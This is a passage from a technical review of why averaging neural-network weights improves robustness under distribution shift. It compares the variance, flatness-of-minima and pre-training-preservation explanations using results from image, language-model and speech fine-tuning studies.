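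The invented numbers below show the consequences for an average of four models. The target is 1, and a prediction above 0.5 counts as correct. The accuracies are calculated assuming normally distributed predictions, and the locality term is zero.

| Test data | Bias² | Variance | Covariance | Error, one model | Error, average | Accuracy, one model | Accuracy, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
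| ID | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 69% | 78% |
| Diversity shift | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 64% | 70% |
| Correlation shift | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 31% | 22% |

Averaging removes twice as much squared error under the diversity shift as in distribution, which fits Ramé and colleagues' argument. But accuracy improves slightly less under the shift, by about 7 points compared with 8 in distribution, so a theory of squared error does not guarantee larger accuracy gains out of distribution.

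Under the correlation shift, averaging still removes 0.09 of squared error, the same amount as in distribution. Accuracy falls because the mean prediction, 0.3, is on the wrong side of 0.5, so reducing the variance makes the prediction wrong more often. This fits the results on ColoredMNIST, where a digit's colour is a single spurious cue and an average of 20 models scored 50.8, compared with 51.7 for one model.

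### The DomainBed results

DomainBed is a benchmark of five image datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. The experimenter trains on all domains but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for every domain. Ramé and colleagues used a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet. They initialized the final layer either randomly or by linear probing, which trains that layer first with the rest of the network frozen.

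| Method | Random start | Linear probing |
|---|---|---|
| One model, the best of 20 on ID validation data | 64.6 | 65.6 |
| Average of checkpoints from one run | 66.6 | 67.1 |
| Output-space ensemble of 20 runs | 67.1 | 67.2 |
| DiWA, 20 runs | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| DiWA, 60 runs | 67.1 | 68.0 |

The best result, 68.0, beat SWAD's previous record of 66.9. Much of that lead comes from linear probing, since DiWA with a random start beat SWAD by only 0.2 points, even with 60 runs.

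The gains from adding models fit the formula only loosely. Under the formula, the error that averaging can still remove is proportional to $1/M$, so going from 5 models to 20 should help 4.5 times as much as going from 20 to 60. With linear probing, the first step raised accuracy by 0.5 points (from 67.1 to 67.6) and the second by 0.4 points. Accuracy is not squared error and differences this small are noisy, but the second gain is larger than expected. The 60 runs also used three different splits of the training data, which probably lowered the covariance. Ramé and colleagues mention this benefit, but they name the larger $M$ as the main reason for the improvement.

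Ramé and colleagues tested the role of diversity more directly on OfficeHome, a dataset of everyday objects, with artworks as the unseen domain. They measured the diversity of two models by dividing the number of errors the models did not share by the number they did. When models were more diverse, averaging their weights improved more on their mean individual accuracy. This relationship grew steeper as the number of models $M$ rose from 2 to 9, as the factor $(M-1)/M$ in front of the covariance predicts. Models from separate runs were also more diverse than checkpoints from one run. As more models were added to each kind of average, up to 60, the average of models from separate runs gradually became more accurate than the average of checkpoints from one run.

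These experiments are good evidence that a weight average behaves like an ensemble and that shared errors limit its gains, but much weaker evidence about where the diversity comes from. Models that rely on different spurious features would also make different errors, so the spurious feature view predicts the same relationship.

### Whether averaging can help when a cue stops working

The two views conflict most directly over correlation shift. Ramé and colleagues state that no weight-averaging method can tackle it, while Lin and colleagues say that averaging helps precisely when the relation between spurious features and labels changes.

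Part of the disagreement is about definitions. In the example of the brown dog on grass, the cues no longer match the label, which most people would call a change in correlation. But the animal is still a dog, and no training image shows a dog like it. Under the definitions in DiWA, the example is diversity shift, because the inputs are unfamiliar and the correct labelling has not changed. In Lin and colleagues' formal model, random noise makes every input possible in training, and the shift also changes the label probabilities.

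The substantive part concerns variance. Suppose that each training run learns shape plus one cue, and chance decides whether that cue is background or fur. The table gives the squared error summed over the three classes, with a target of 1 for dog and 0 for the others:

| Test image | Background model | Fur model | Bias² | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown dog on grass | (0.4, 0.6, 0) | (0.4, 0, 0.6) | 0.54 | 0.18 |
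| Dotted dog on grass | (0.4, 0.6, 0) | (0.4, 0.6, 0) | 0.72 | 0 |

Each model has an error of 0.72 on each image. On the brown dog, averaging one model of each kind removes the variance of 0.18 and corrects the prediction. On the dotted dog, there is no variance to remove. A broken cue therefore adds to the bias when every run relies on it or when the cues all mislead in the same direction. If runs rely on cues that disagree, some of the error is variance, which averaging can reduce.

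The DiWA decomposition allows for this because it does not specify the source of the variance. The claim that correlation shift affects only the bias comes from the further assumptions. In the wide-network approximation, the starting weights fix how the network measures similarity, and training does not change it, so two runs from the same start cannot learn different cues. The labels also do not appear in the variance formula.

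Some evidence also counts against the strong form of the claim. Cha and colleagues tested their averaging method on the Background Challenge, which measures how easily misleading backgrounds, the kind of cue in dispute, fool a classifier. The averaged model did better than ordinary training, scoring 11.8 against 8.7, though both scores are low. ColoredMNIST is close to the worst case for averaging because it has a single cue that every model can learn easily.

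### Variance over training runs and variance over environments

In Lin and colleagues' theoretical model, the classifier is fitted to the training distribution itself, as if the training set were infinite, and the features each network uses are fixed in advance. The only randomness comes at test time, when each training link between a class and a spurious feature survives with probability $1-p$. Otherwise, the class gets an attribute drawn at random from those of the three classes, possibly its original one. If $p = 0.3$, dogs get another animal's background with probability 0.2.

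Each set of draws is a new environment, and accuracy is a mean over environments. Suppose that a classifier's margin is $a + \frac{S}{n}\sum_j s_j$, where $a$ comes from invariant features, $S$ is the total weight on $n$ spurious features, and each $s_j$ is $+1$ or $-1$ as in the earlier two-class example. If the $s_j$ have variance $v$ and pairwise covariance $c$, the variance of the margin over environments is

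$$S^2\left[\frac{1}{n}v + \frac{n-1}{n}c\right].$$

This is the DiWA formula with features in place of models. In the two-class example, where each cue misleads 30% of the time, $a = 1$, $S = 2$ and $v = 0.84$. The mean margin is 1.8 with one cue or two. The variance is 3.36 with one cue and 1.68 with two independent cues, which is why the average made fewer errors.

Spurious feature diversification is a variance argument, at least in this simplified form, but the variance is across environments rather than training runs. A network can have one kind of variance without the other. If every training run yields the same classifier, and that classifier relies only on background, its predictions do not vary between runs, but its accuracy varies widely between environments.

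When runs learn different cues, averaging reduces both at once. These are the margins for the background and fur models on two images of a dog:

| | Grass, black fur | Floor, brown fur |
|---|---|---|
| Background model | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| Fur model | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Each column shows the variation between training runs, and each row shows the variation between environments. Both variances are 0.36 before averaging and zero afterwards. An experiment that measured only the gain in accuracy could not distinguish between the explanations.

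The accounts make different predictions about a single network. A network that used both cues at half strength would have a margin of 0.4 on both images without any averaging. If averaging helps by reducing variance over environments, this network should do as well as the average. In the DiWA account, a single run keeps its full training variance however many cues it uses. The accounts also differ for runs that all rely on the same cues, because averaging those runs could cancel random differences between them but could not add new cues.

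### The flat-minima view

Picture the loss as a landscape over all possible settings of the weights. Cha and colleagues measure flatness at a point by moving a fixed distance from it in 100 random directions and recording the mean rise in loss. A small rise means that the point is flat. Their theory uses a stricter quantity, the worst training loss within a distance $\gamma$:

$$\hat{\mathcal{E}}^{\gamma}(\theta) = \max_{\|\Delta\|\le\gamma} \hat{\mathcal{E}}(\theta+\Delta).$$

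In a narrow valley this worst-case loss is high even if the loss at the bottom is zero.

Distribution shift changes the loss landscape, so weights that were good for the training data may no longer be good. A simple example shows how flatness can help. Suppose that the training loss is zero inside a circle of radius 1 and equals the distance from the circle outside it. Two runs end at opposite edges, $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, and their average is at the centre. All three have zero training loss. If the shift moves the circle upwards by 0.5, each run has a loss of $\sqrt{1.25} - 1 \approx 0.12$, and if it moves the circle by 1, each has a loss of about 0.41. The average has zero loss in both cases, so its advantage over the two runs is greater under the larger shift.

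Contour plots by Cha and colleagues show something similar for real networks. On PACS, a DomainBed dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, ordinary training ended near the edge of a flat region of the training loss. The average of three checkpoints lay near the centre of that region and of the corresponding region for the unseen domain.

Their formal result bounds the loss on a target domain $\mathcal T$ for a model trained on $I$ domains $\mathcal D_i$. With high probability,

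$$\mathcal{E}_{\mathcal T}(\theta) < \hat{\mathcal{E}}^{\gamma}(\theta) + \frac{1}{2I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\mathrm{Div}(\mathcal D_i,\mathcal T) + \text{a sampling term}.$$

Div measures how different two distributions of inputs are, from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with no overlap. The sampling term depends on the size of the training set and on $\gamma$. A second theorem bounds how much worse the model with the lowest worst-case loss can do on the target domain than the best possible model there. For simplicity, Cha and colleagues assume that one labelling rule holds in every domain. If the rule changed between domains, that would add a separate term, which flatness does not affect.

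SWAD, short for Stochastic Weight Averaging Densely, is their method for finding flat regions. It averages weights from a single run:

1. Fine-tune the network as usual, at a constant learning rate, and track the loss on ID validation data.
2. Start collecting weights when the validation loss stops improving for three readings.
3. Collect the weights after every training step.
4. Stop when the validation loss has stayed at least 30% above its value at the start of collection for six readings (20% for one dataset), and average everything collected.

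SWAD scored 66.9 on DomainBed, against a published 63.3 for ordinary training. The fairer comparison is with Cha and colleagues' own rerun of ordinary training, which scored 64.2. The rerun beat the published score largely because they trained three times as long on the biggest dataset. SWAD also reached flatter points than ordinary training in every comparison on PACS.

In a separate PACS experiment, SWAD raised OOD accuracy from 85.3 to 87.1 and ID accuracy from 96.6 to 97.7. CutMix, which trains on images made by pasting together parts of other images, raised ID accuracy almost as much but lowered OOD accuracy by 1.5 points, so better ID accuracy alone does not explain SWAD's OOD gain. However, SWAD removed about 32% of ID errors and only 12% of OOD errors.

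### Objections to the flatness explanation

Ramé and colleagues object that the bound only adds a term for flatness to a term for distribution shift. A flatter solution therefore lowers the bound by the same amount whether the shift is large or small, so the bound does not explain why averaging would help more out of distribution than in distribution.

The bound is also uninformative when no image could come from both the training and target domains, as with photographs and sketches. Div is then 2 and the shift term is 1, and the loss in the theorem cannot exceed 1 anyway. Neither problem affects the picture of the moving circle, in which flatness does matter more as the shift grows, but the theorem does not formalise that picture.

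The other objections come from experiments with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that directly minimises the worst loss near the current weights. If flatness explained why averaging helps, SAM should help about as much, and combining the two should help more.

| OOD accuracy | Ordinary training | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Cha and colleagues, DomainBed, no averaging | 63.3 | 64.5 |
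| Cha and colleagues, DomainBed, SWAD | 66.9 | 65.5 |
| Ramé and colleagues, OfficeHome artworks, no averaging | 62.9 | 63.5 |
| Ramé and colleagues, OfficeHome artworks, 20 runs | 67.3 | 66.7 |
| Ramé and colleagues, OfficeHome artworks, 60 runs | 67.7 | 67.4 |

SAM helps slightly on its own, but averages of SAM models do worse than averages of ordinary ones. Whether SAM or averaging finds flatter solutions depends on how one measures flatness. Cha and colleagues used random perturbations on PACS and found that averaging gave flatter solutions than SAM. Ramé and colleagues measured the total curvature of the loss on OfficeHome and found that SAM's solutions were at least comparably flat.

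The results of combining SAM with weight averaging are more telling. Ramé and colleagues report that averaging checkpoints from a SAM run gave flatter solutions than either technique alone, but lower OOD accuracy than averaging checkpoints from an ordinary run. This evidence is not conclusive, because the differences on OfficeHome are small and come from one domain, and Cha and colleagues did not tune SAM's settings when they combined it with SWAD.

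Cha and colleagues had already conjectured in the SWAD paper that averaging does poorly with SAM because SAM reduces the diversity of weights that averaging needs. Ramé and colleagues later measured the diversity of predictions and found that checkpoints from a SAM run were indeed more alike. This is a partial defense of the flatness view, but it gives diversity a role of its own, which means accepting much of the variance view.

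### What the two views explain

The variance view has a better-developed argument than the flatness view for why averaging helps more out of distribution (OOD). Runs disagree more on unfamiliar images, so averaging their weights should reduce squared error more there, which usually but not always means a larger gain in accuracy. The flatness view's argument for the larger OOD gains is intuitive, but its bound does not support that argument.

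Both views can explain how an average beats its parents, but the DiWA formula fits soups better than WiSE-FT. It assumes that all the models come from the same distribution of training procedures, and a pre-trained model and its fine-tuned descendant do not. For two fixed models with errors $e_1$ and $e_2$, the error of the output average satisfies

$$\left(\frac{e_1+e_2}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{e_1^2+e_2^2}{2} - \frac{(e_1-e_2)^2}{4}.$$

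Averaging improves on the parents' mean squared error by an amount that depends only on how much the parents disagree, and this disagreement need not be random. If the correct output is 0.5 and the models systematically predict 0.3 and 0.7, averaging cancels their biases. The rule that averaging leaves bias unchanged therefore does not hold for WiSE-FT. A later bias-variance analysis of over-adaptation directly studies the pair of models that WiSE-FT averages.

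Fokoué (2025), in *A General Weighting Theory for Ensemble Learning*, makes a related argument about averaging models' outputs. When a method's predictions barely vary between training samples, as with smoothing splines, he argues that combining models helps mainly by weighting them unequally to reduce bias. The theory does not address distribution shift, and its main example does not meet its own condition that a model's weight never increase with its complexity. It still supports the narrower point that ensembles can help in ways other than reducing variance.

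The remaining fact is that averaging weights sometimes beats averaging outputs. The variance view does not explain it, because it treats the weight average as an approximation to the output average and puts the difference into the locality term, whose sign it does not predict. Ramé and colleagues leave a full analysis to future work. Their results for 20 models on OfficeHome artworks show the difference going both ways:

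| Training runs | Weight average | Output average |
|---|---|---|
| Same initial classifier, similar settings | 67.3 | 66.1 |
| Different initial classifiers, similar settings | 65.0 | 67.5 |
| Same initial classifier, widely varied settings | 56.6 | 64.3 |

Starting from different initial classifiers made the models more diverse, which helped when averaging their outputs but hurt when averaging their weights. Here, lowering covariance conflicts with the need to keep the weights close together.

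*A Distributional Optimisation Perspective on Combining Models in Deep Learning* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares averaging models' outputs with averaging low-rank adapters, which are small sets of weights that fine-tuning adds to a fixed network. For standard loss functions, the training loss of an output average is convex in the mixture of models, so it never exceeds the mean loss of the individual models. Averaged adapters lack this guarantee because the network's non-linearity makes their loss non-convex in general.

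The flatness view at least gives a reason why weight averages and output averages might differ. A weight average is a point in the loss landscape and can lie in the middle of a flat region, whereas an output average usually does not correspond to any single setting of the weights. Flatness therefore cannot explain why output averages help, including when the networks have different architectures.

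## The view that averaging preserves what pre-training learned

Unlike the variance and flatness views, the preservation view gives the pre-trained model a central role in the average. Pre-training on a large, varied dataset gives a network features that are useful for many tasks. Fine-tuning on a smaller dataset overwrites some of them and also fits noise in the new labels. Averaging moves the weights part of the way back to their pre-trained values, which undoes much of this damage and keeps much of what the model learned from fine-tuning. This could work even if the two models relied on the same spurious features. ImageNet-R is the clearest example among the WiSE-FT results. Fine-tuning lowered CLIP's accuracy there by 12 points, and averaging recovered all of them.

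Hao, Pan and colleagues (2025) turned this view into a mathematical theory in *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They use "overadaptation" to mean fine-tuning that fits the new data so closely that performance suffers even on the new task. Two of them, Yifan Hao and Tong Zhang, also worked on the spurious feature paper.

### A linear model of fine-tuning

The theory replaces the network with a linear model, which predicts $x^\top\theta$ from a feature vector $x$. Task 1 stands for pre-training and Task 2 for fine-tuning, and each has $n$ training examples with noisy labels. The true weights for the two tasks are mostly the same, but differ by a random vector $d$ whose coordinates each have variance of about $\zeta$.

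The pre-trained model $\theta_{pre}$ is the smallest set of weights that fits the Task 1 labels exactly. The fine-tuned model $\theta_{ft}$ is the set of weights closest to $\theta_{pre}$ that fits the Task 2 labels exactly, including their noise. Hao and colleagues also consider a gentler kind of fine-tuning, which stands for stopping early. With $X$ and $y$ for the Task 2 inputs and labels, it minimises

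$$\frac{1}{n}\|X\theta - y\|^2 + \lambda\|\theta-\theta_{pre}\|^2,$$

and the solution is $\theta_{pre} + X^\top(XX^\top + n\lambda I)^{-1}(y - X\theta_{pre})$. (The printed version leaves out the first $\theta_{pre}$, which the later formulas need.)

The model fits noise in both tasks, but the noise does much harm only in fine-tuning (Task 2). Task 1 has far more feature dimensions than examples, so the fitted noise spreads over many directions and does little harm, which statisticians call benign overfitting. The Task 2 inputs vary in a number of dimensions comparable to the number of examples, so the noise distorts each dimension more.

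Hao and colleagues justify the linear model by pointing out that fine-tuning moves the weights only a little. Near $\theta_{pre}$, a network's output is roughly linear in its weights, and the gradients $\nabla f(x, \theta_{pre})$ act as the features. In the linear model, averaging weights is the same as averaging outputs, so the theory cannot explain why one sometimes works better than the other. The features also stay fixed, so fine-tuning changes only how much weight each one gets and cannot overwrite them as the informal story describes.

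### Bias and variance of the three models

It is easiest to follow the calculation along a single direction that the fine-tuning data cover. Treat the pre-trained weight there as exactly right for Task 1, so the right weight for Task 2 is $\theta_{pre} + d$. Fine-tuning learns $d$ plus an error $e$ that comes from label noise. If the labels have noise variance $\sigma^2$ and the squared inputs in that direction sum to $s$, then $e$ has variance $v = \sigma^2/s$. The average with mixing coefficient $\alpha$ is $\theta_{pre} + \alpha(d + e)$, and its expected squared error on Task 2 is

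$$\underbrace{(1-\alpha)^2\zeta}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\alpha^2 v}_{\text{variance}}.$$

Hao and colleagues use "bias" for error due to the difference between the tasks and "variance" for error due to label noise. In this direction, the pre-trained model's error is entirely bias, and the fine-tuned model's is entirely variance. The best mixing coefficient, $\zeta/(\zeta+v)$, gives an error of $\zeta v/(\zeta+v)$, which is lower than either model's.

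On Task 1, anything fine-tuning adds is an error, so the expected squared error is $\alpha^2(\zeta+v)$. With $\zeta = 2$ and $v = 1$, the errors are:

| Model | Task 2 bias | Task 2 variance | Task 2 error | Task 1 error | Both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained, $\alpha = 0$ | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| $\alpha = 1/3$ | 0.89 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| $\alpha = 1/2$ | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
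| $\alpha = 2/3$ | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| Fine-tuned, $\alpha = 1$ | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The full result adds up such terms over all directions. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance of the Task 2 inputs and $P = X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}X$ the projection onto the directions that the fine-tuning examples cover. The Task 2 error of the average is then approximately

$$\zeta\,\mathrm{tr}\{(I-\alpha P)^2\Sigma\} + \alpha^2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}\{(XX^\top)^{-2}X\Sigma X^\top\}.$$

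Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives the pre-trained model, and setting it to 1 gives the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model keeps some bias here because $n$ examples cannot cover every direction in which the inputs vary.

### The main theorem

Let $\lambda^* = \sigma^2/(n\zeta)$, and let $\alpha'$ be the mixing coefficient that minimises the Task 2 error for a given penalty $\lambda$. Under conditions on the number of dimensions, the noise and the difference between the tasks, Hao and colleagues prove that, with high probability:

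1. On Task 2, fine-tuning with a penalty of up to $2\lambda^*$ has a lower error than fine-tuning without one, which in turn has a lower error than the pre-trained model.
2. On the two tasks together, averaging with the pre-trained model lowers the error further, for the same penalties and any $\alpha$ from $\alpha'/2$ up to 1.
3. On Task 2 alone, averaging lowers the error of the fine-tuned model if the penalty is below $\lambda^*$ (or absent) and $\alpha$ is between $\alpha'$ and 1.

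In the third result, averaging improves Task 2 performance only when the penalty was too weak. At $\lambda = \lambda^*$ the formula for $\alpha'$ gives exactly 1, because the penalty already balances bias and variance optimally in every direction. Hao and colleagues claim that averaging is more effective than regularisation, but for Task 2 alone their theorem supports this only for weak penalties. Their simulation of Task 2 alone used $\lambda = 10^{-7}$, to imitate the difficulty of tuning, although the best value in their two-task simulation was $10^{-4}$.

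The case for averaging is stronger when both tasks matter. In every direction, the best compromise is half the change that would be best for Task 2 alone. Fine-tuning with $\lambda^*$ and averaging at $\alpha = 0.5$ produces exactly this change. A stronger penalty cannot produce it, because it shrinks the change more in some directions than in others.

Hao and colleagues present their theory as an addition to the spurious feature account. They credit the earlier paper with showing that more varied features improve OOD robustness, and ask why averaging both helps on the fine-tuning task and reduces forgetting. Although they criticise earlier theories for assuming models with few parameters relative to the data, their own theory has no spurious features, and in it each task is tested on the same distribution as its training data.

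### The language model experiments

Hao and colleagues fine-tuned three language models on Dolly, a dataset of instructions and responses. They tested them on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions for which GPT-4 grades the answers from 1 to 10. Without early stopping, the scores of Llama-3-8B fell quickly as training went on. The table gives results after one pass through the data:

| Fine-tuning method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
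|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 5.68 | 6.57 | 6.52 |
| Penalty on the size of the weights | 5.84 | 6.81 | 6.59 |
| The same, averaged with the pre-trained model | 5.96 | 7.10 | 6.83 |
| Penalty on distance from the pre-trained weights | 5.78 | 6.68 | 6.65 |
| The same, averaged with the pre-trained model | 5.85 | 6.84 | 6.89 |

Averaging raised the score in all six comparisons, by 0.07 to 0.29. The gains for Llama are uncertain because five runs of the averaged Llama model with the size penalty scored between 5.84 and 6.01, and the lowest only equals the score without averaging. The gains for Qwen and Gemma are mostly larger, but Hao and colleagues did not repeat those runs.

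They also measured forgetting with MMLU and Commonsense-QA, two tests of general knowledge and reasoning. For a given MT-Bench score, averaged Llama models generally scored higher on these tests than fine-tuned ones, especially with $\alpha$ above 0.5. When they fine-tuned Llama with low-rank adapters, averaging raised the MT-Bench score from 5.83 to 5.99 but barely changed the other two scores (73.71 to 73.87 on Commonsense-QA and 65.29 to 65.31 on MMLU).

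These results fit the theory but don't isolate its mechanism. MT-Bench includes maths and coding, which are not among Dolly's categories, so the averaged models may have done better because they kept old skills, not because averaging removed noise. A direct test would vary the label noise. The theory predicts that averaging has no benefit on Task 2 when the labels are noiseless, and a larger benefit as they get noisier.

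### Averaging compared with penalising distance

An established method called $L^2$-SP penalizes distance from the pre-trained weights by adding $\frac{\delta}{2}\|\theta-\theta_{pre}\|^2$ to the fine-tuning loss, where $\delta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Both $L^2$-SP and WiSE-FT keep the weights near the pre-trained ones, and in some cases they produce the same model.

Suppose that the fine-tuning loss is quadratic around its minimum $\theta_{ft}$, with a matrix of curvatures $H$. The penalised loss is

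$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta_{ft})^\top H(\theta-\theta_{ft}) + \tfrac{\delta}{2}\|\theta-\theta_{pre}\|^2,$$

and setting its gradient to zero gives

$$\theta = (H+\delta I)^{-1}(H\theta_{ft} + \delta\theta_{pre}).$$

Along a direction with curvature $h$, the solution is an average with mixing coefficient $h/(h+\delta)$. With $\delta = 1$, it keeps 80% of the fine-tuning change where the curvature is 4 and 50% where it is 1. WiSE-FT keeps the same fraction in every direction. The two methods therefore agree exactly only if the loss is quadratic, training reaches the minimum, and the curvature is the same in every direction in which fine-tuning moved the weights. These conditions hold approximately at best in real networks.

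Another penalty matches WiSE-FT without the equal-curvature condition. Replacing $\|\theta-\theta_{pre}\|^2$ with $(\theta-\theta_{pre})^\top H(\theta-\theta_{pre})$ gives the solution $(\theta_{ft}+\delta\theta_{pre})/(1+\delta)$, a plain weight average. For a linear model with squared error, this penalty measures how much the predictions change on the fine-tuning inputs, so weight averaging amounts to penalising those changes, whereas $L^2$-SP penalises changes in the weights.

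*RoFt-Mol* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of fine-tuning networks that predict molecular properties. For networks with self-supervised pre-training, which uses no human labels, WiSE-FT did well on classification but poorly on regression, where $L^2$-SP did better.

Even the classification result is modest. For one such network, Mole-BERT, tested on molecules with unfamiliar core structures, WiSE-FT beat plain fine-tuning on five of eight datasets but had a slightly lower mean AUC (73.6 against 73.8). AUC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones.

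Liu and colleagues suggest that regression needs more task-specific knowledge, which would make a step back toward pre-training more harmful. The difference in metrics may also contribute. If averaging shrinks all of a model's predictions by the same factor, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but the regression error can rise sharply.

### Recognising birds from outside the training set

Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026) tested preservation more directly in *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned a large CLIP-style model on CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species, then tested it on 348 classes from another dataset, NABirds, that do not occur in CUB-200. The model had to match each photograph to the bird's name or, in a harder test, to a description that left the name out.

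| $\alpha$ | CUB-200, by name | Held-out birds, by name | Held-out birds, by description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pre-trained) | 88.8 | 82.9 | 13.9 |
| 0.25 | 90.9 | 83.6 | 14.6 |
| 0.5 | 91.5 | 82.3 | 15.1 |
| 0.75 | 91.4 | 78.1 | 15.0 |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 91.1 | 71.6 | 13.7 |

At $\alpha = 0.5$, accuracy on held-out birds was 82.3, compared with 71.6 for the fine-tuned model, and accuracy on CUB-200 was also slightly higher (91.5 against 91.1). The preservation view predicts this pattern. But the 10.7-point rise on held-out birds only recovers accuracy lost in fine-tuning, since the pre-trained model already scored 82.9.

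The average at $\alpha = 0.25$ beat both parents on held-out birds by 0.7 points. In a second run, which trained on names together with descriptions, the margin was only 0.2. The pre-trained model's own score differed by 0.1 between the two evaluations, so a margin of 0.2 is weak evidence of a gain. The description test gives better evidence. In the second run, the average at $\alpha = 0.5$ scored 17.0 on that test for held-out birds, against 13.9 and 15.1 for its parents, and 41.7 for CUB-200, against 34.5 and 35.8. Each run used one random seed and the same pre-trained model.

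In the linear theory, the squared error on Task 1 is proportional to $\alpha^2$. If held-out birds belonged entirely to Task 1, the averaged model at $\alpha = 0.5$ would lose about 2.8 points of accuracy, a quarter of the 11.4 lost in fine-tuning. It actually lost 0.7. The comparison is loose because the theory describes squared error rather than accuracy, but the small drop suggests that some of what the model learned from CUB-200 also helped with other birds.

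The study also complicates the idea that fine-tuning overwrites features. In a related run with a different training method, Onda and colleagues classified held-out birds using only the image encodings, assigning each photograph to the class whose other photographs had the most similar encodings on average. Accuracy fell from 90.9% before fine-tuning to 88.4% after it, while accuracy when matching images to class names ended at 70.8%. Most of the visual information survived, and fine-tuning did more damage to the match between images and text.

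### A speech study in which interpolation did not help

*Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (Gündüz, 2026) reports a less favourable result. Gündüz fine-tuned Whisper large-v3, OpenAI's speech recognition model, on 875 hours of Turkish audio, then averaged the fine-tuned weights with the original ones at $\alpha$ from 0.3 to 0.7. On the main test set, the word error rate rose steadily as the average moved closer to the original model.

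That test set was in distribution. Its 4,181 clips came from a corpus that also supplied 184 hours of the training audio, although no clip was in both. Fine-tuning had lowered the error on it from 20.28% to 17.06%, so moving back toward the pre-trained weights mostly gave up useful learning. The theory of overadaptation allows for a gain even on such data, but Gündüz tested no values between 0.7 and 1, where a small gain might have appeared.

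The closest thing to an OOD test was FLEURS-TR, a set of recordings of people reading Wikipedia sentences. Gündüz kept it out of training but used a separate part of the same dataset to decide when to stop training. The original model had an error rate of 8.26%, the fine-tuned model 8.34% and the average at $\alpha = 0.7$ 8.32%. Fine-tuning did almost no damage here, so averaging had little to repair. The study does show that interpolation can make results worse when the fine-tuned model is better on the data that matter, but it barely tests the claim about distribution shift.

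An earlier model in the study would have made a better test. Fine-tuning a smaller Whisper model had raised its error on FLEURS-TR recordings, most of them with added noise or compression, from 10.92% to 13.49%. Gündüz averaged this model with a further fine-tuned version of it, which had an error of 13.11%, and the averaged model's error was 13.13%. He attributes the failure to leaving the original model out of the average, and the preservation view would predict failure in that case. But the two models were also closely related, so the variance and spurious feature views would not predict much of a gain either.

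The preservation view can explain some of the benefit of averaging fine-tuned models with each other. If fine-tuning moves two models equally far from the pre-trained weights in perpendicular directions, their average is $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ times as far from those weights as either model. Averaging keeps the changes that the models share and shrinks the rest, so the averaged model also moves partly back toward the pre-trained weights.

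This view explains another of Gündüz's results less naturally. An average of three checkpoints from the large-v3 run had a lower error than the best single checkpoint on all four of his test sets, including 8.16% against 8.34% on FLEURS-TR. Interpolating toward the original model had barely helped there, so the variance view seems to fit better, though the differences are small and come from one run.

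Fine-tuning does not always do the damage that the preservation view assumes. Gündüz fine-tuned two speech models with different architectures, Whisper and MMS, on 12.5 hours of Kazakh speech from one source and tested them on five other kinds of recording. Overall, Whisper's error rose by 2.23 points and MMS's fell by 3.46. Whisper's error rose by 6.72 points on podcasts but fell by 10.02 on parliamentary speech. On the preservation view, averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones should help Whisper most on podcasts and might well hurt it on parliamentary speech. Gündüz did not try averaging.

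### Whether the average can beat both parents

In the linear theory, the averaged model can beat both the pre-trained and fine-tuned models on the fine-tuning task, but it never beats the pre-trained model on the pre-training task. The first prediction fits ImageNet, where the averaged CLIP model scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned one. The second is harder to reconcile with ImageNet Sketch. If CLIP learned to recognise sketches in pre-training and partly lost that ability during fine-tuning, the averaged model should score no higher than the zero-shot model's 48.2, but it scored 53.9.

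The conflict disappears if the theory allows fine-tuning to make two separate changes, one that helps on sketches and one that hurts. For instance, the model might learn more exactly what each ImageNet class covers and also come to expect photographic textures. Let each change have size 1, and measure squared error relative to a model with only the helpful change. The pre-trained model lacks the helpful change, so its error is 1. The fine-tuned model has the harmful change, so its error is also 1. The halfway average has half of each change, so its error is $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$. Averaging can therefore produce a model that performs better than either original, as long as the two originals are wrong in different ways.

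The same mechanism can produce FalseFalseTrue images. Suppose that a pre-trained model recognizes dogs only roughly and gives a photograph of a brown dog the logits (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) for dog, cow and camel. Fine-tuning improves its recognition of dogs but also makes it associate brown fur with camels, so the logits become (0.6, 0, 0.8). Both models are wrong, but the average of their outputs is (0.5, 0.25, 0.45), which correctly ranks dog first.

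Only the fine-tuned model relies on a spurious feature in this example, so the average does not benefit from more diverse spurious features. The average works because fine-tuning strengthened the evidence for dog and averaging halved the influence of fur. The preservation view can therefore explain how an average can be more accurate than both parents even without diverse spurious features, but the explanation still requires the parents to make different errors.

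## Whether the averaged models rely on different features

For an average of two models to beat both, the models usually need to make different errors, and several explanations can account for that difference. The spurious feature explanation claims more specifically that the models rely on different spurious features and that their average relies on both sets. The theory of Lin and colleagues depends on the models having different features. In that theory, if two models learn exactly the same features, averaging either their outputs or their weights gives the same accuracy as a single model.

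### What a heat map can show

The direct evidence on real images consists of heat maps made with Grad-CAM. A late layer of an image classifier holds many grids of numbers, called channels, and each channel is active wherever the image contains some pattern. Grad-CAM takes one image and one class and measures how much a small increase in each channel would raise that class's logit. If $A_k(i,j)$ is the activity of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$ and $w_k$ is its average effect on the logit, the heat map is

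$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_k A_k(i,j)\Big).$$

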